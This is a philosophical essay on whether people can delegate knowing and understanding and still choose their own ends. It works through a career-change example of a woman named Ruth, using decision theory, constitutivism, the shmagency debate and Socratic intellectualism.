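# Whether human agency can be separated from knowledge and thinking

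## The argument and its terms

Philosophers use "agency" to mean the capacity to form intentions and act on them. People disagree about how far that capacity depends on what a person knows and understands. The disagreement matters in practice because people hand over much of their knowing and thinking to others. Some hold that a person can do this more or less without limit and still decide what to aim at. Others reply that people work out what to aim at largely by understanding things for themselves, so someone who gives up that understanding will be less able to decide.

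An ordinary example is Ruth, who is forty-one and has left her job in a county planning office with savings that will last about a year. She has no debts, and nobody is telling her what to do. She has thought of training as a nurse, walking across northern Spain, helping on her brother's farm, and learning to build wooden boats, which she has liked the idea of since she was a girl but knows nothing about. She could do any of these, but she can't tell which is right, and she half suspects that the right thing isn't on the list.

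### Agency, ends, understanding, delegation

Ruth has agency on the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this account, a being has agency if it can act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. Anscombe and Davidson took from Aristotle the idea that such a reason is a short inference, with one premise giving the agent's goal and another giving the agent's view of how to reach it. Ruth wants to be in Santiago by the first of June and the walk takes about five weeks, so she sets off in late April. Michael Bratman and others later argued that intentions are more than desires added to beliefs, since people also make long plans and reason from them. Ruth can do all of this, but she has nothing to put in the goal premise.

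An end is anything a person aims at. If Ruth trains as a nurse because nurses find work easily, the training is an instrumental end, meaning she wants it for the sake of something else. If she wants to look after sick people for its own sake, that is a final end. A single course of action can be both, and people are often unsure which it is for them. The dispute is mostly about final ends, since everyone agrees that learning things changes instrumental ones. For example, a walker who hears that the bridge is down picks another road.

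Knowledge here means grasping that something is so, and a person can gain it by being told. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), telling Ruth that the next train arrives at 4:15 is enough for her to know it. Understanding means grasping how and why things are connected, well enough to explain them and reason about new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

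The philosopher Alison Hills has an example closer to Ruth's problem. Someone may accept on testimony that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet only vaguely understand how the reason supports the conclusion. Such a person can repeat the reason but has trouble applying it, and might have no idea whether it also covers a neighbour who is behind on the rent.

Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, argue that understanding requires no special mental abilities beyond those that ordinary knowledge already involves. There may also be more than one kind of understanding. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart distinguishes grasping a correct explanation, grasping how the parts of a whole subject fit together, and a practical kind that consists in skill. For Ruth, these might mean learning why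 larch planking lasts, how timber, tools and customers make up a trade, and how to plank a hull. On Stuart's account, she has the practical kind only if she has learned the skill and is responsible for having it, so it is presumably the hardest kind for someone else to have for her.

Delegation is giving a piece of work, including the work of understanding, to another person, an institution or a machine. It often involves deference, which means accepting a judgement because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Kant complained of people who believe they need not think so long as they can pay, and who rely on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor to judge their diet.

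*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the Oxford Handbook of Kant, uses Kant's own images to separate two conditions that he conflated. A toddler in a wheeled baby walker isn't, strictly speaking, walking. A child in leading strings walks on its own legs while an adult steers from behind. Ruth could pay a careers adviser for a verdict and simply follow it, like the toddler in the walker, or she could think the year through herself and let the adviser steer her thinking, like the child in leading strings. The argument applies most strongly to the first case, because only the adviser has the grounds for the verdict.

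### The separation view

According to the separation view, a person can delegate knowing and thinking and still choose their own ends. Much of the view's appeal comes from how well delegation already works. Ruth's accountant can tell her how long her savings will last, her doctor can tell her whether her knee will stand five hundred miles, and a map spares her from learning the roads of Galicia. This help leaves her purposes unchanged and gives her more time to pursue them. A rule against relying on experts would be silly. *Kant on Enlightenment* grants that Kant's complaint is "too drastic" as a blanket objection to such reliance, because the division of labour makes sense, but it finds his worry about conscience much stronger.

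The view descends from David Hume's claim that reason serves the passions. In recent writing on technology, Bau (2026) takes a related view in *The Art of Wanting*, predicting that the work left to people will be "the work of wanting", though he counts understanding as part of wanting well.

Medical practice has partly adopted the separation view. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel described the informative model, which they considered dominant at the time. In this model, the patient's values are already "well defined and known", and the patient lacks only facts. The physician supplies the facts, the patient's values determine the treatment, and the physician carries it out. Other writers they discuss call this a division of labour between facts and values.

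As an example, they imagined a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm breast tumour that has not spread to the lymph nodes. She is recently divorced and has just gone back to work. The informative physician tells her that overall survival is about 80% at ten years whether she has the breast removed or has only the lump removed and then has radiation. Removing the lump without radiation carries a 30% to 40% chance of the tumour recurring in the breast. The evidence on chemotherapy for cancers like hers is mixed, and there are trials she could join. The physician then leaves the decision to her.

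That is a respectful way to treat someone who knows what she wants, as the people in the everyday examples do. Ruth had decided to walk to Santiago before she unfolded the map, and a client normally has purposes before going to the accountant. These cases are good evidence that delegation doesn't change the ends a person already has, but poor evidence about how a person comes to have ends, which is Ruth's difficulty. A defender of separation can answer that ends come from something else, such as temperament, upbringing or desire, and that Ruth should consult her feelings and leave the research to others. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether that answer is right.

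### The dependence view

Linus Lee, a software researcher who writes online as thesephist, takes the opposing view in a three-sentence note, *Updates on 2025/8/14* (2025): "Knowledge and agency are so inseparably entwined." He adds that knowledge has no value without the agency to act on it, and that agency requires knowledge of one's environment, which brings the power to explain and change it.

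A defender of the separation view could accept nearly all of that. Ruth has to know where the boatyards are before she can go to one, and a directory will tell her. Lee's remarks establish that acting takes knowledge. They don't establish that wanting does, and for that the dependence view needs a longer argument. It holds that people form their ends largely through their own understanding, so that they cannot hand over the understanding and keep the forming of ends as it was. Set out in steps, it runs:

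1. A capacity to act leaves open what a person will do.
2. People form their ends largely through understanding.
3. The understanding that forms a person's ends must be largely their own.

So a person who delegates that understanding gives up one means of discovering what is worth doing. People also find good things by luck or by copying friends, which is consistent with the argument.

Ruth's situation provides most of the support for claim (1). She is as capable of acting in January, when she has four options and has not decided, as in March, when she has signed on at a yard. Refuting the claim would require deriving ends from the mere fact of being an agent. Some philosophers, known as constitutivists, argue that certain aims or norms follow from what it is to be an agent. To refute the claim, however, these aims would have to be specific enough for Ruth to use them to choose between nursing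 and boats. An aim like keeping her plans consistent would not narrow her options.

In claim (2), "form" covers acquiring an end, making it more definite, and dropping it. Suppose Ruth spends a month at the yard. In January she has only a vague, peaceful idea of "boats". By February she understands how a hull goes together and why the owner is losing money. She may find that she wants to help keep this particular way of building alive, which she could not have wanted before because she didn't know it existed. Or she may find that she only liked being on the water and doesn't care for carpentry. The word "largely" is there because hunger, temperament and upbringing also supply ends.

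The claim would be doubtful if people's final ends mostly stayed the same as their understanding of a subject grew, and only their choice of means changed. It would also be doubtful if people wanted things first and then gained understanding in order to get them. This second possibility makes the claim harder to test. People who like boats read about boats, so finding that interest and understanding go together would not show which came first.

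The word "own" in claim (3) could mean that Ruth worked the thing out by herself or just that she now has it. The argument requires only the second meaning. If the boatbuilder explains his trade until she can reason about it, he has taught her, and she hasn't delegated her understanding. But if a careers adviser studies the trade and Ruth, then tells her "boats", she has a verdict without the understanding that led the adviser to it.

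How much this matters depends on how easily understanding passes from one person to another. Myles Burnyeat held that expressing understanding does not normally impart it, whereas expressing knowledge can impart knowledge. Linda Zagzebski argues that each person has to grasp things first-hand, and Hills argues that understanding is an ability and that abilities are hard or impossible to pass on by telling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Stephen Grimm, in which I ask why you are late, you say "traffic", and I seem to understand straight away. Kenneth Boyd adds that nobody can do my believing for me either, yet people still gain knowledge from testimony.

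Grimm's example works because the listener already knows about roads and meetings, and Grimm accepts that the listener needs conceptual scaffolding of this kind. The example shows that understanding can pass quickly between people who already share most of it, but Ruth has no such background in boatbuilding. Easy transmission would not by itself refute the claim, since Ruth would still have the understanding even if she gained it from a single sentence. A counterexample would be a person who never acquires the understanding, takes the adviser's verdict, and still ends up with aims as definite and as well suited to her as if she had understood.

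The three claims are also about forming an end, while the conclusion is about *discovering* what is worth doing. Ruth's understanding might lead her to form an end that wastes a year. To close this gap, the argument has to assume that she can be wrong about what is worth doing, and that understanding helps her to be wrong less often. The first assumption can be quite weak. It is enough that, by March, Ruth can see that what she wanted in January was a mistake by standards she herself accepts. But somebody who thinks that a thing is worth doing just because a person wants to do it could accept all three claims and still reject the conclusion.

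### A strong reading and a moderate one

The strong reading of the dependence view, that a person without understanding has no ends at all, is false as it stands. A baby reaching for a bottle wants something but understands very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers go further and credit simple organisms with a basic kind of agency that involves no mental representation. One could rescue the strong reading by counting any awareness of the thing wanted as understanding, but nobody can delegate that sort of awareness, so the claim would then have no bearing on delegation.

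The moderate reading is the one worth arguing about. On this reading, a person who understands less has ends that are fewer, vaguer or borrowed. If Ruth has never heard that shipwrights draw a hull full size on the floor before they cut any wood, she can't make learning to do it one of her ends. If she knows nothing about crafts, her end may be no more specific than doing something with her hands. If she enrols as a nurse because an adviser told her to, her end is borrowed. She still forms the intention to train and acts on it, so her agency, as defined above, is intact. Any loss is in where her ends come from and how substantial they are.

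Two of the other models that Emanuel and Emanuel described fit this reading. In the interpretive model, the patient's values are often half-formed and in conflict, and the physician's job includes helping her work out what they are. With the same 43-year-old patient, this physician listens, then suggests that fighting the cancer matters to her, but so does having time outside the hospital in a year when her life has already been upended. Those values favor radiation and count against chemotherapy, and the physician asks her whether that is right. In the deliberative model, the physician also argues for some values over others, and recommends a clinical trial partly because it would help women who fall ill later. Both physicians do much of the patient's thinking with her. Whether the end she adopts is her own or the doctor's depends on whether she comes to see what the doctor sees.

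One could test the moderate reading by comparing people who delegate most of their understanding of a field with similar people who don't. The reading would be wrong if the delegators' aims in that field were as many and as definite as the others', and no more dependent on an adviser. Dependence is the hardest of these to measure, but there is a rough test. Suppose the careers adviser calls Ruth in her second week of nursing school to say that he mixed up her file with another client's. If that makes her stop wanting to be a nurse, her aim depended on him.

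## What the capacity to act tells us about what a person will do

Claim (1) of the dependence view is that a capacity to act leaves open what a person will do. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, is well suited to testing this claim because its standard model separates what an agent believes from what the agent wants.

### What the standard model of choice leaves blank

In that model, an agent chooses among several acts without being sure which of several states the world is in. She assigns a probability, p(s), to each state s, and a utility, u(a,s), to the result of doing act a in state s. The utility measures how much she would value that result. The expected utility of an act is the sum of p(s)·u(a,s) over all the states, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

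Suppose Ruth has narrowed her list to the boatyard and nursing school, and she is unsure only whether the yard will survive the year. She puts the chance at 40%. The table shows her choice for each of four sets of utilities.

| What Ruth wants | Yard, if it survives (40%) | Yard, if it closes (60%) | Nursing, either way | Expected utility of the yard | Expected utility of nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
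| A secure income | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2.8 | 6 |
| To learn a craft | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7.4 | 3 |
| To be at the yard, for no further reason | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To be in nursing school, for no further reason | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ruth holds the same beliefs in every row and does the arithmetic equally well. If she wants a secure income, the yard scores 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.8 against 6 for nursing, so she enrols in nursing. If she wants to learn a craft, the yard scores 7.4 against 3, because she will learn a good deal there even if it fails, so she chooses the yard. Someone could know all of Ruth's beliefs, and know that she makes decisions flawlessly, and still have no idea which she will choose.

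The last two rows assign 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, a method that fits any choice. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses the computer scientist Rohin Shah's example of a creature that just twitches. The creature maximises expected utility if its utility is 1 for twitching exactly as it does.

Those two rows are cheating as psychology, because an observer can fill in the numbers only after seeing what Ruth does, so nobody could use them to predict anything. An economist who wants predictions has to restrict the utilities to things that people care about, such as money, comfort and company. But those restrictions come from experience of people, not from the definition of an agent. In any case, the first two rows contain only ordinary wants, and they already send Ruth in opposite directions.

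Decision theorists place some conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses one called transitivity. If Ruth likes the farm at least as much as nursing school, and boats at least as much as the farm, she should like boats at least as much as nursing school. The usual defence is that breaking this rule costs money. Suppose Ruth prefers the farm to nursing school, boats to the farm, and nursing school to boats. She gives up a place at nursing school for the farm, swaps the farm for boats, then pays $50 to swap boats for nursing school, which leaves her where she started but with $50 less.

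Ruth's four options make six pairs. If she prefers one option in each pair, there are 64 possible patterns of preference, and 24 of them are transitive. The transitivity rule excludes the other 40, but it doesn't favour any option, because nursing, the walk, the farm and boats each come top in six of the 24.

Ruth doesn't have a full set of preferences anyway, since she can't tell which option is right. Many theorists don't consider this irrational. Most follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person *could* complete her preferences without breaking the other rules, and Ruth could complete hers in any of the 24 ways.

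In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed a method for measuring how strongly a person wants things, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. Say Ruth ranks nursing lowest, then the farm, then boats. The tester offers her a choice between the farm for certain and a lottery that gives her boats if she wins and nursing if she loses, and adjusts the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of boats, the farm sits three quarters of the way up her scale from nursing to boats. The method works well on someone who can answer the tester's questions, but in January Ruth would have no answer to give.

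This means that a person could meet decision theory's whole standard for a rational agent and still be in Ruth's position. That isn't a failing in the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "a minimal account of rationality" that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

### Whether behaviour reveals a person's goals

An observer who couldn't predict Ruth's choice in January also couldn't learn her goals just by watching her, however long they watched. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by observing them, but the result applies to any observer.

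They generously assumed that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which they call her policy. They then described the person as having two parts. Her reward function scores each action in each situation, and so represents her goals. Her planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer has to work out her reward function and planner from her policy.

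Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given some planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Suppose Ruth goes to the yard every day and works hard. Several combinations of reward function and planner would produce exactly this behaviour. The most natural is that she likes building boats and is fairly good at getting what she likes. But she might also want nothing and have a planner that sends her to the yard regardless. Her reward function might give one point for whatever she does at each moment, and she always takes the point. Or she might hate boats and have a planner so reliably wrong that she always does the opposite of what would serve her goals.

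Most people would reject all but the natural reading as absurdly contrived. The obvious justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. But Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a hypothesis, and by this measure the contrived readings are simple too. Any pairing of a planner with a set of goals must contain enough information to produce the policy. The pairing in which Ruth wants nothing contains very little else, so it is close to the simplest possible. The reading in which she hates boats and gets everything backwards is about as complex as the one in which she loves them, since the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

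The natural reading is probably longer, because it has to include every detail of how Ruth falls short of her goals. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of Ruth would have to include how much such numbers affect her, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural reading is longer, but they present this as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

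People read one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what human beings tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that nobody could get these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. Ruth's brother can tell that she likes the yard because he already knows a lot about people and about her. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an adviser who assumed nothing did for Ruth, she might have a set of goals for which it was at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

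The theorem goes from what people do to what they want, whereas claim (1) starts from a capacity. But the theorem has a second half, described in the paper as "even more trivial", that goes in the same direction as claim (1). For any planner and any policy the planner can produce, there is some reward function for which it will produce that policy. So however good or bad Ruth is at planning, she would follow any course of conduct her planner can produce if she had suitable goals. This is claim (1) in mathematical form. It depends on the assumption that a person's goals are separate from her way of pursuing them, which philosophers who think that agency brings goals with it would reject.

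### The praise of "high agency"

The point matters because people so often recommend agency as though it were a plan for living. In *All the Worst People Seem to Want to Be ‘High Agency’*, an essay for the New York Times, Haigney (2026) describes how the phrase "high agency" spread from Silicon Valley into general use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put "Become high agency" first when asked which skills to develop in the age of AI. Job interviewers at technology companies now ask applicants whether they are "mimetic" or "agentic". One of Haigney's writing students at Yale took the idea to mean sewing your own button back on.

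In jasmi.news' *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a guide to Silicon Valley slang, getting a dream job by emailing strangers counts as fairly high agency, and quitting it to grow strawberries counts as even higher. The same person could be praised as high-agency for pursuing a job and later for giving it up, so the term doesn't describe what the person wants.

Cate Hall, a former lawyer who has written a book on agency, gives the most careful popular definition. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, she defines agency as the capacity to "see and act on all of the degrees of freedom that life offers." She divides this into noticing what one could do and then doing it.

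Noticing what one could do is a kind of knowledge. Ruth may have assumed all her life that boatbuilders start at sixteen. If a yard twenty miles away takes on adults for a small wage, she was free to go there all along, but by Hall's definition she had less agency until she found out. Agency as Hall defines it therefore includes more than the capacity to form intentions and act on them, and somebody who stopped learning about the world would gradually lose some agency.

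This supports the dependence view no more than Linus Lee's remarks did. A friend could do the noticing for Ruth, but she would still have to decide whether to go, and seeing another option doesn't help someone who can't choose among the ones she already has.

Haigney objects that people praise agency without attaching any value to it. Zahl (2026), in *Another Week Ends*, quotes her comparison with courage, the word people once used for standing up to Nazi Germany. She writes that courage has a moral meaning, whereas agency "tells us nothing of direction." In an interview, Keen On's *Agency, Agency, Agency*, she said that "Dictators are quite high agency."

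Hall replied in *Agency is for sociopaths*, on her blog Useful Fictions. She begins with a parody in which she finds bodybuilders vain, and so has chosen to stay weak and never let anyone see her lift more than five pounds. She argues that agency, like physical strength or intelligence, is a general tool that is neither good nor bad. She agrees that many bad people have a lot of it, and suggests they do because they care less what others think and so feel freer to break with custom. She thinks that is a reason for decent people to acquire more. Haigney had asked, "You can just do things, sure, but what will you do?" Hall answers that readers of the New York Times have plenty of causes but too little will to act on them.

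The parody works as a defence of agency, since the vanity of bodybuilders is a poor reason to be weak. But Hall concedes everything that claim (1) requires. If agency is like strength, we can't tell what a person will do with it just from knowing that she has it. Strength may still influence a person's life a little, as strong people get asked to move furniture and some of them come to enjoy it. This is consistent with claim (1), that a capacity leaves open what a person will do, because a slight influence leaves it open too.

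Hall and Haigney disagree about whether nerve or purpose is scarcer, and neither offers data. Hall says that a good-hearted bystander could produce ten ideas for improving the neighbourhood if somebody held a gun to their head. She is probably right, and Ruth could do the same. But having a list of good things to do is different from wanting to do one of them, and from being too timid to start. A pep talk helps with timidity, but it won't do much for Ruth, who has already left her job, or for patients with apathy, who can act but seldom begin to.

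Hall's history suggests that she doesn't think of agency purely as a tool. She graduated from Yale Law School and clerked for a federal judge, but she told her interviewers at Asterisk that until she was about thirty she was highly ambitious without having much agency, because she had never reflected on the path she was following. She also said that she liked the idea of asking what a person would want if they were wiser and knew more. On this richer notion, agency includes having thought about one's aims, so it is no longer neutral in the way that strength is. A person could delegate any amount of thinking and keep a practical knack for getting things done, but they would lack agency in the richer sense if someone else did the reflecting on their path.

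Karlsson, a Swedish essayist, includes forming goals in his definition of agency, which combines autonomy, the capacity to work out one's own goals, with efficacy, the ability and willingness to pursue them. In his early twenties he gave up writing essays because no magazine in Sweden paid for them. He had treated being a writer, having a publisher and earning a salary from writing as the same thing. He later realized that he cared only about thinking on the page, which he could have supported with a day job.

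By Karlsson's definition, a person with agency will usually have goals, but the ability to form goals is not itself a goal, just as the ability to learn languages is not knowledge of a particular language. Nobody could have predicted Karlsson's essays just from knowing that he was autonomous. He found out what he wanted by understanding more clearly what a writer's life involves, which supports claim (2).

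### Whether being an agent brings aims with it

Some philosophers deny that agency is a neutral capacity. If they are right, a description of acting will include something about what the agent knows or aims at, and the formal models are wrong from the start because they leave this out.

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that acting intentionally involves a special kind of knowledge. If someone asks Ruth what she is doing, she can answer "fitting a plank" without looking, while a visitor across the yard has to look. If she answered that she hadn't realised she was doing it, she wasn't doing it intentionally. Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the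 detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Ruth's knowledge of what she is doing resembles the shopper's list because it guides the action and doesn't merely record it.

If Anscombe is right, nobody can act without knowing something. Donald Davidson produced a well-known counterexample in the 1970s. A man presses hard with his pen because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies, although he doesn't know that he is.

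Anscombe's defenders can reply that the man does know that he is writing and that he is trying to make copies. He can also check the sheets and press harder if the last one is faint, which is partly why it seems right to call the copying intentional. If he had a single attempt and no control over the result, success would look more like luck. The example does show that a person need not know that she is achieving what she intends, but it does not refute the weaker claim that she must know what she is doing under some description.

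The weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't help with the choice between boats and nursing. Ruth knows that she is fitting a plank because she has already decided to fit one. The client who enrols in nursing school on an adviser's word also knows, without observation, that she is enrolling. She would pass Anscombe's test even though she delegated all the thinking behind her decision.

Anscombe does add one requirement that bears on ends. If someone asks Ruth why she is fitting the plank, then why she wants the hull finished, and so on, the questions properly stop only when she mentions something she sees as desirable. A person who wanted a saucer of mud but couldn't say what was good about having one would baffle us. This rules out some aims, or at least some ways of having them. But Ruth can say something good about all four of her options, which is why she can't choose.

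Christine Korsgaard tries to derive much more from agency. She starts from the idea that an action has to come from the whole person. Suppose Ruth wakes up wanting to be a nurse, drives to the boatyard after lunch and books a flight to Spain in the evening, each time because that is her strongest impulse. On Korsgaard's view, a series of impulses is moving Ruth's body, and no single agent is in charge. To act, Ruth has to decide among her impulses on a principle she can stand by tomorrow, and in doing so she makes herself into one person. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution. She argues that two principles in particular make it possible: taking the means to one's ends, and Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could will everyone to follow.

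Korsgaard also holds that most of a person's reasons come from what she calls practical identities, descriptions under which someone values herself, such as sister, citizen or nurse. Most of these identities depend on chance facts about a person's life. But to value herself under any of them, Ruth must value being a creature that needs such identities to act, and Korsgaard argues that this commits Ruth to valuing the same thing in other people.

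Philosophers dispute nearly every step of this argument. But if the steps all hold, Ruth has learned that she shouldn't change course with every mood and that she mustn't use other people merely as tools, so she can't cheat her brother out of his farm. She may still help him run it, become a nurse, build boats, or walk to Santiago, because on Korsgaard's own account specific reasons come from particular identities, and Ruth is still deciding which identity to take on.

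David Velleman's proposal is closer to Ruth's difficulty. *Practical Reflection* (1989) opens with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why. The person knows the street well, but stops until the reason comes back. Velleman takes this to show that people want to understand what they are doing while they do it. According to him, this desire influences everything that counts as an action, usually without the person noticing. When someone has several competing motives, the desire for self-understanding inclines her further toward whichever action would make the most sense to her, given her character, her history and her other desires.

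The aim of understanding herself would give Ruth some guidance. She has liked the idea of wooden boats since she was a girl, so she could make sense of herself working at the yard, whereas she would not know how to explain enlisting in the navy. However, nearly all of this guidance comes from facts about Ruth. A woman with the same aim who had spent her childhood looking after a sick grandmother might find that nursing made more sense.

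The aim also seems to favour familiar actions. After years in a county planning office, the most intelligible thing Ruth could do might well be to apply for another planning job. Velleman can reply that she also has to make sense of her boredom, and that going back would be hard to reconcile with it. That reply seems right, and it again relies on something Ruth has learned about herself, which does not follow from her being an agent.

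### The "shmagent" and whether anyone can opt out

Philosophers with views like Korsgaard's and Velleman's are called constitutivists. They face the questions of how much they can derive from agency and why anyone should care about the result. David Enoch raised the second question in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution, it can reply that it then doesn't care about acting and is "perfectly happy being a shmagent".

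The objection compares agency to a game. The rules of chess bind a person who has some reason to play, and that reason has to come from outside the game. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. His *Shmagency Revisited* restates the point that norms built into agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have, unless there is some independent reason to be an agent.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, because anyone who plays chess, keeps a promise or runs a business is also acting intentionally. Second, it is closed under reflection. A person can stop playing chess while she considers whether to continue, but she cannot set agency aside while she considers whether to remain an agent, because weighing reasons about what to do is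 part of being one.

A person can still leave agency, for instance by falling asleep or by suicide. Ferrero argues that someone considering suicide is looking for a good enough reason, and so is an agent while she considers it. A being that was indifferent to reasons couldn't raise Enoch's challenge. If it happened to utter the words of the challenge, it would threaten the theory no more than a parrot trained to recite them.

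Enoch had anticipated part of this. He says that perhaps nobody can leave the game of agency, but one could play it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers with a man who plays chess at gunpoint. The man moves the pieces correctly but is only pretending to play, and he would break the rules as soon as it suited him. He can be alienated from the game in this way because he is really doing something else, which is saving his life. Pretending is itself an intentional action, so somebody who pretended to be an agent would be one.

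Ferrero's argument succeeds against the shmagent as a partner in discussion. It is less clear whether the argument gives the standards of agency any authority, because a person might be unable to avoid following a standard and still wonder whether it is a good one. Ferrero allows for this by separating closure from stability and accepting that an agent who reflects on agency might not endorse it. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

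The outcome of the shmagency dispute makes little difference to claim (1). The dispute is over whether the standards of agency bind people, whereas claim (1) is about how much those standards settle. Ferrero sets that second question aside, but mentions that critics, including Kieran Setiya, consider agency too thin a basis for substantive principles. Ruth isn't a shmagent, because she accepts the standards of agency and tries hard to meet them, but she still doesn't know what to do in the spring.

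Ferrero even imagines someone very like her, a person who suspends all her ordinary activities to re-evaluate them. He observes that agency is then the only activity she is still engaged in. If she can be fully an agent while all her particular pursuits are suspended, then none of those pursuits is part of what it is to be an agent.

On the most generous reading, these arguments still show that Ruth must have some idea of what she is doing, see something good in what she aims at, take the means to her ends, and stick to her principles for longer than a mood lasts. If Korsgaard's whole case works, Ruth must respect other people as well. She also has a standing reason to gather information, since it helps with almost any end. These requirements rule out a life of aimless drifting and perhaps a life of crime, but all four of Ruth's options satisfy them, and so would hundreds of others she hasn't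 thought of.

Only Velleman's version might rank the options, because some of them would make more sense to Ruth than others. But defenders of the separation view would seriously weaken their own position by using it against claim (1). If every action aims at self-understanding, then choosing is partly an exercise in understanding, and a person who hands over the understanding also hands over some of the choosing.

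The adviser's client partly understands herself. She can truthfully say "I'm doing what the adviser recommended," which explains why she enrolled. But it won't help her decide which kind of ward to work on, or whether to stay after a bad winter, unless she goes back to the adviser each time. Velleman's theory is about understanding oneself, so it doesn't follow that Ruth must understand boats. But she could hardly make sense of herself as a boatbuilder without some idea of what boatbuilders do.

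## The case that knowledge finds means but cannot set ends

Claim (2) of the dependence view is that people form their ends largely through understanding. The main objection is that understanding only helps people get what they already want. If that is right, Ruth can leave the study of boats, nursing and the road to Santiago to other people, and she will want the same things she would have wanted if she had studied them herself.

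### Socrates and weakness of will

Plato's Socrates gave knowledge about as much power over conduct as any philosopher has. In the *Meno*, Meno suggests that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether anyone desires bad things, and Meno says that some people do, including some who know the things are bad. Socrates replies that a person who wants something bad because he thinks it is good really wants something good. A person who knows it is bad knows that it will harm him and make him miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. Socrates concludes that nobody desires what is bad, so everyone has the same desire for the good and people differ only in their ability to get it.

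Philosophers call this position Socratic intellectualism. If Socrates is right, anyone who aims at the wrong thing is ignorant of something, and Ruth's difficulty in choosing is a lack of knowledge. This supports the dependence view less than it seems to, because Socrates also treats the desire for the good as part of human nature, so nobody has to learn it. Knowledge then finds the things that will satisfy that desire, which is close to finding means.

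The argument also treats "bad" as if it meant "harmful to the person who wants it". A father who gives his daughter a kidney knows the operation will harm him and wants it anyway. Socrates could say that the father thinks the operation is good on the whole, but then the step about misery no longer works, because the father isn't choosing to be miserable.

The usual objection to Socrates is weakness of will. At six on a February morning, Ruth knows that she should get up and go to the yard, and that she will be glad by nine if she does, but she stays in bed. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates says that most people explain such behavior as being overcome by pleasure, and that they think of knowledge as a slave that any passion can drag about.

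Socrates tries to show that their explanation is absurd. He gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. People call certain pleasures bad only because they lead to disease or poverty, and they call surgery good because it leads to health. But if "pleasant" and "good" mean the same thing, then saying that Ruth did something bad because pleasure overcame her means that she did it because the good overcame her. This could mean at most that she accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, which nobody would do after weighing them correctly. So Ruth must have weighed them wrongly. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do. Socrates concludes that people need an "art of measurement" to correct for the distance.

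This describes some mornings well. At nine Ruth may well say that another hour in bed had seemed enormously important. But Socrates can swap one word for the other only if there is a single kind of good. If Ruth cares about being warm and also about learning a trade, and neither is just a quantity of the other, she can choose warmth without having measured anything wrongly, and may even say as she does so that she is making a mistake.

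Weakness of will therefore counts against Socrates, because it suggests that knowing the best course doesn't guarantee taking it. It counts less against claim (2), which is about how Ruth came to have the end she fails to act on. She still wants to learn the trade while she lies there, which is why she is annoyed with herself.

### Aristotle and Hume on the limits of reasoning

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends but about means" (W. D. Ross's translation). A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and work backwards until they reach something they can do now, which becomes their first step. Aristotle compared this with analysing a figure in geometry. If Ruth wants to be a nurse, she works back from the qualification to the course, from the course to the fee, and from the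 fee to the form on her kitchen table. If she can't raise the fee, she drops the plan.

The doctor in the example is already a doctor, but people also deliberate about whether to become doctors, and Ruth is doing much the same with nursing. The example makes it plausible that every piece of deliberation takes some end for granted, but it doesn't follow that they all take the same end for granted.

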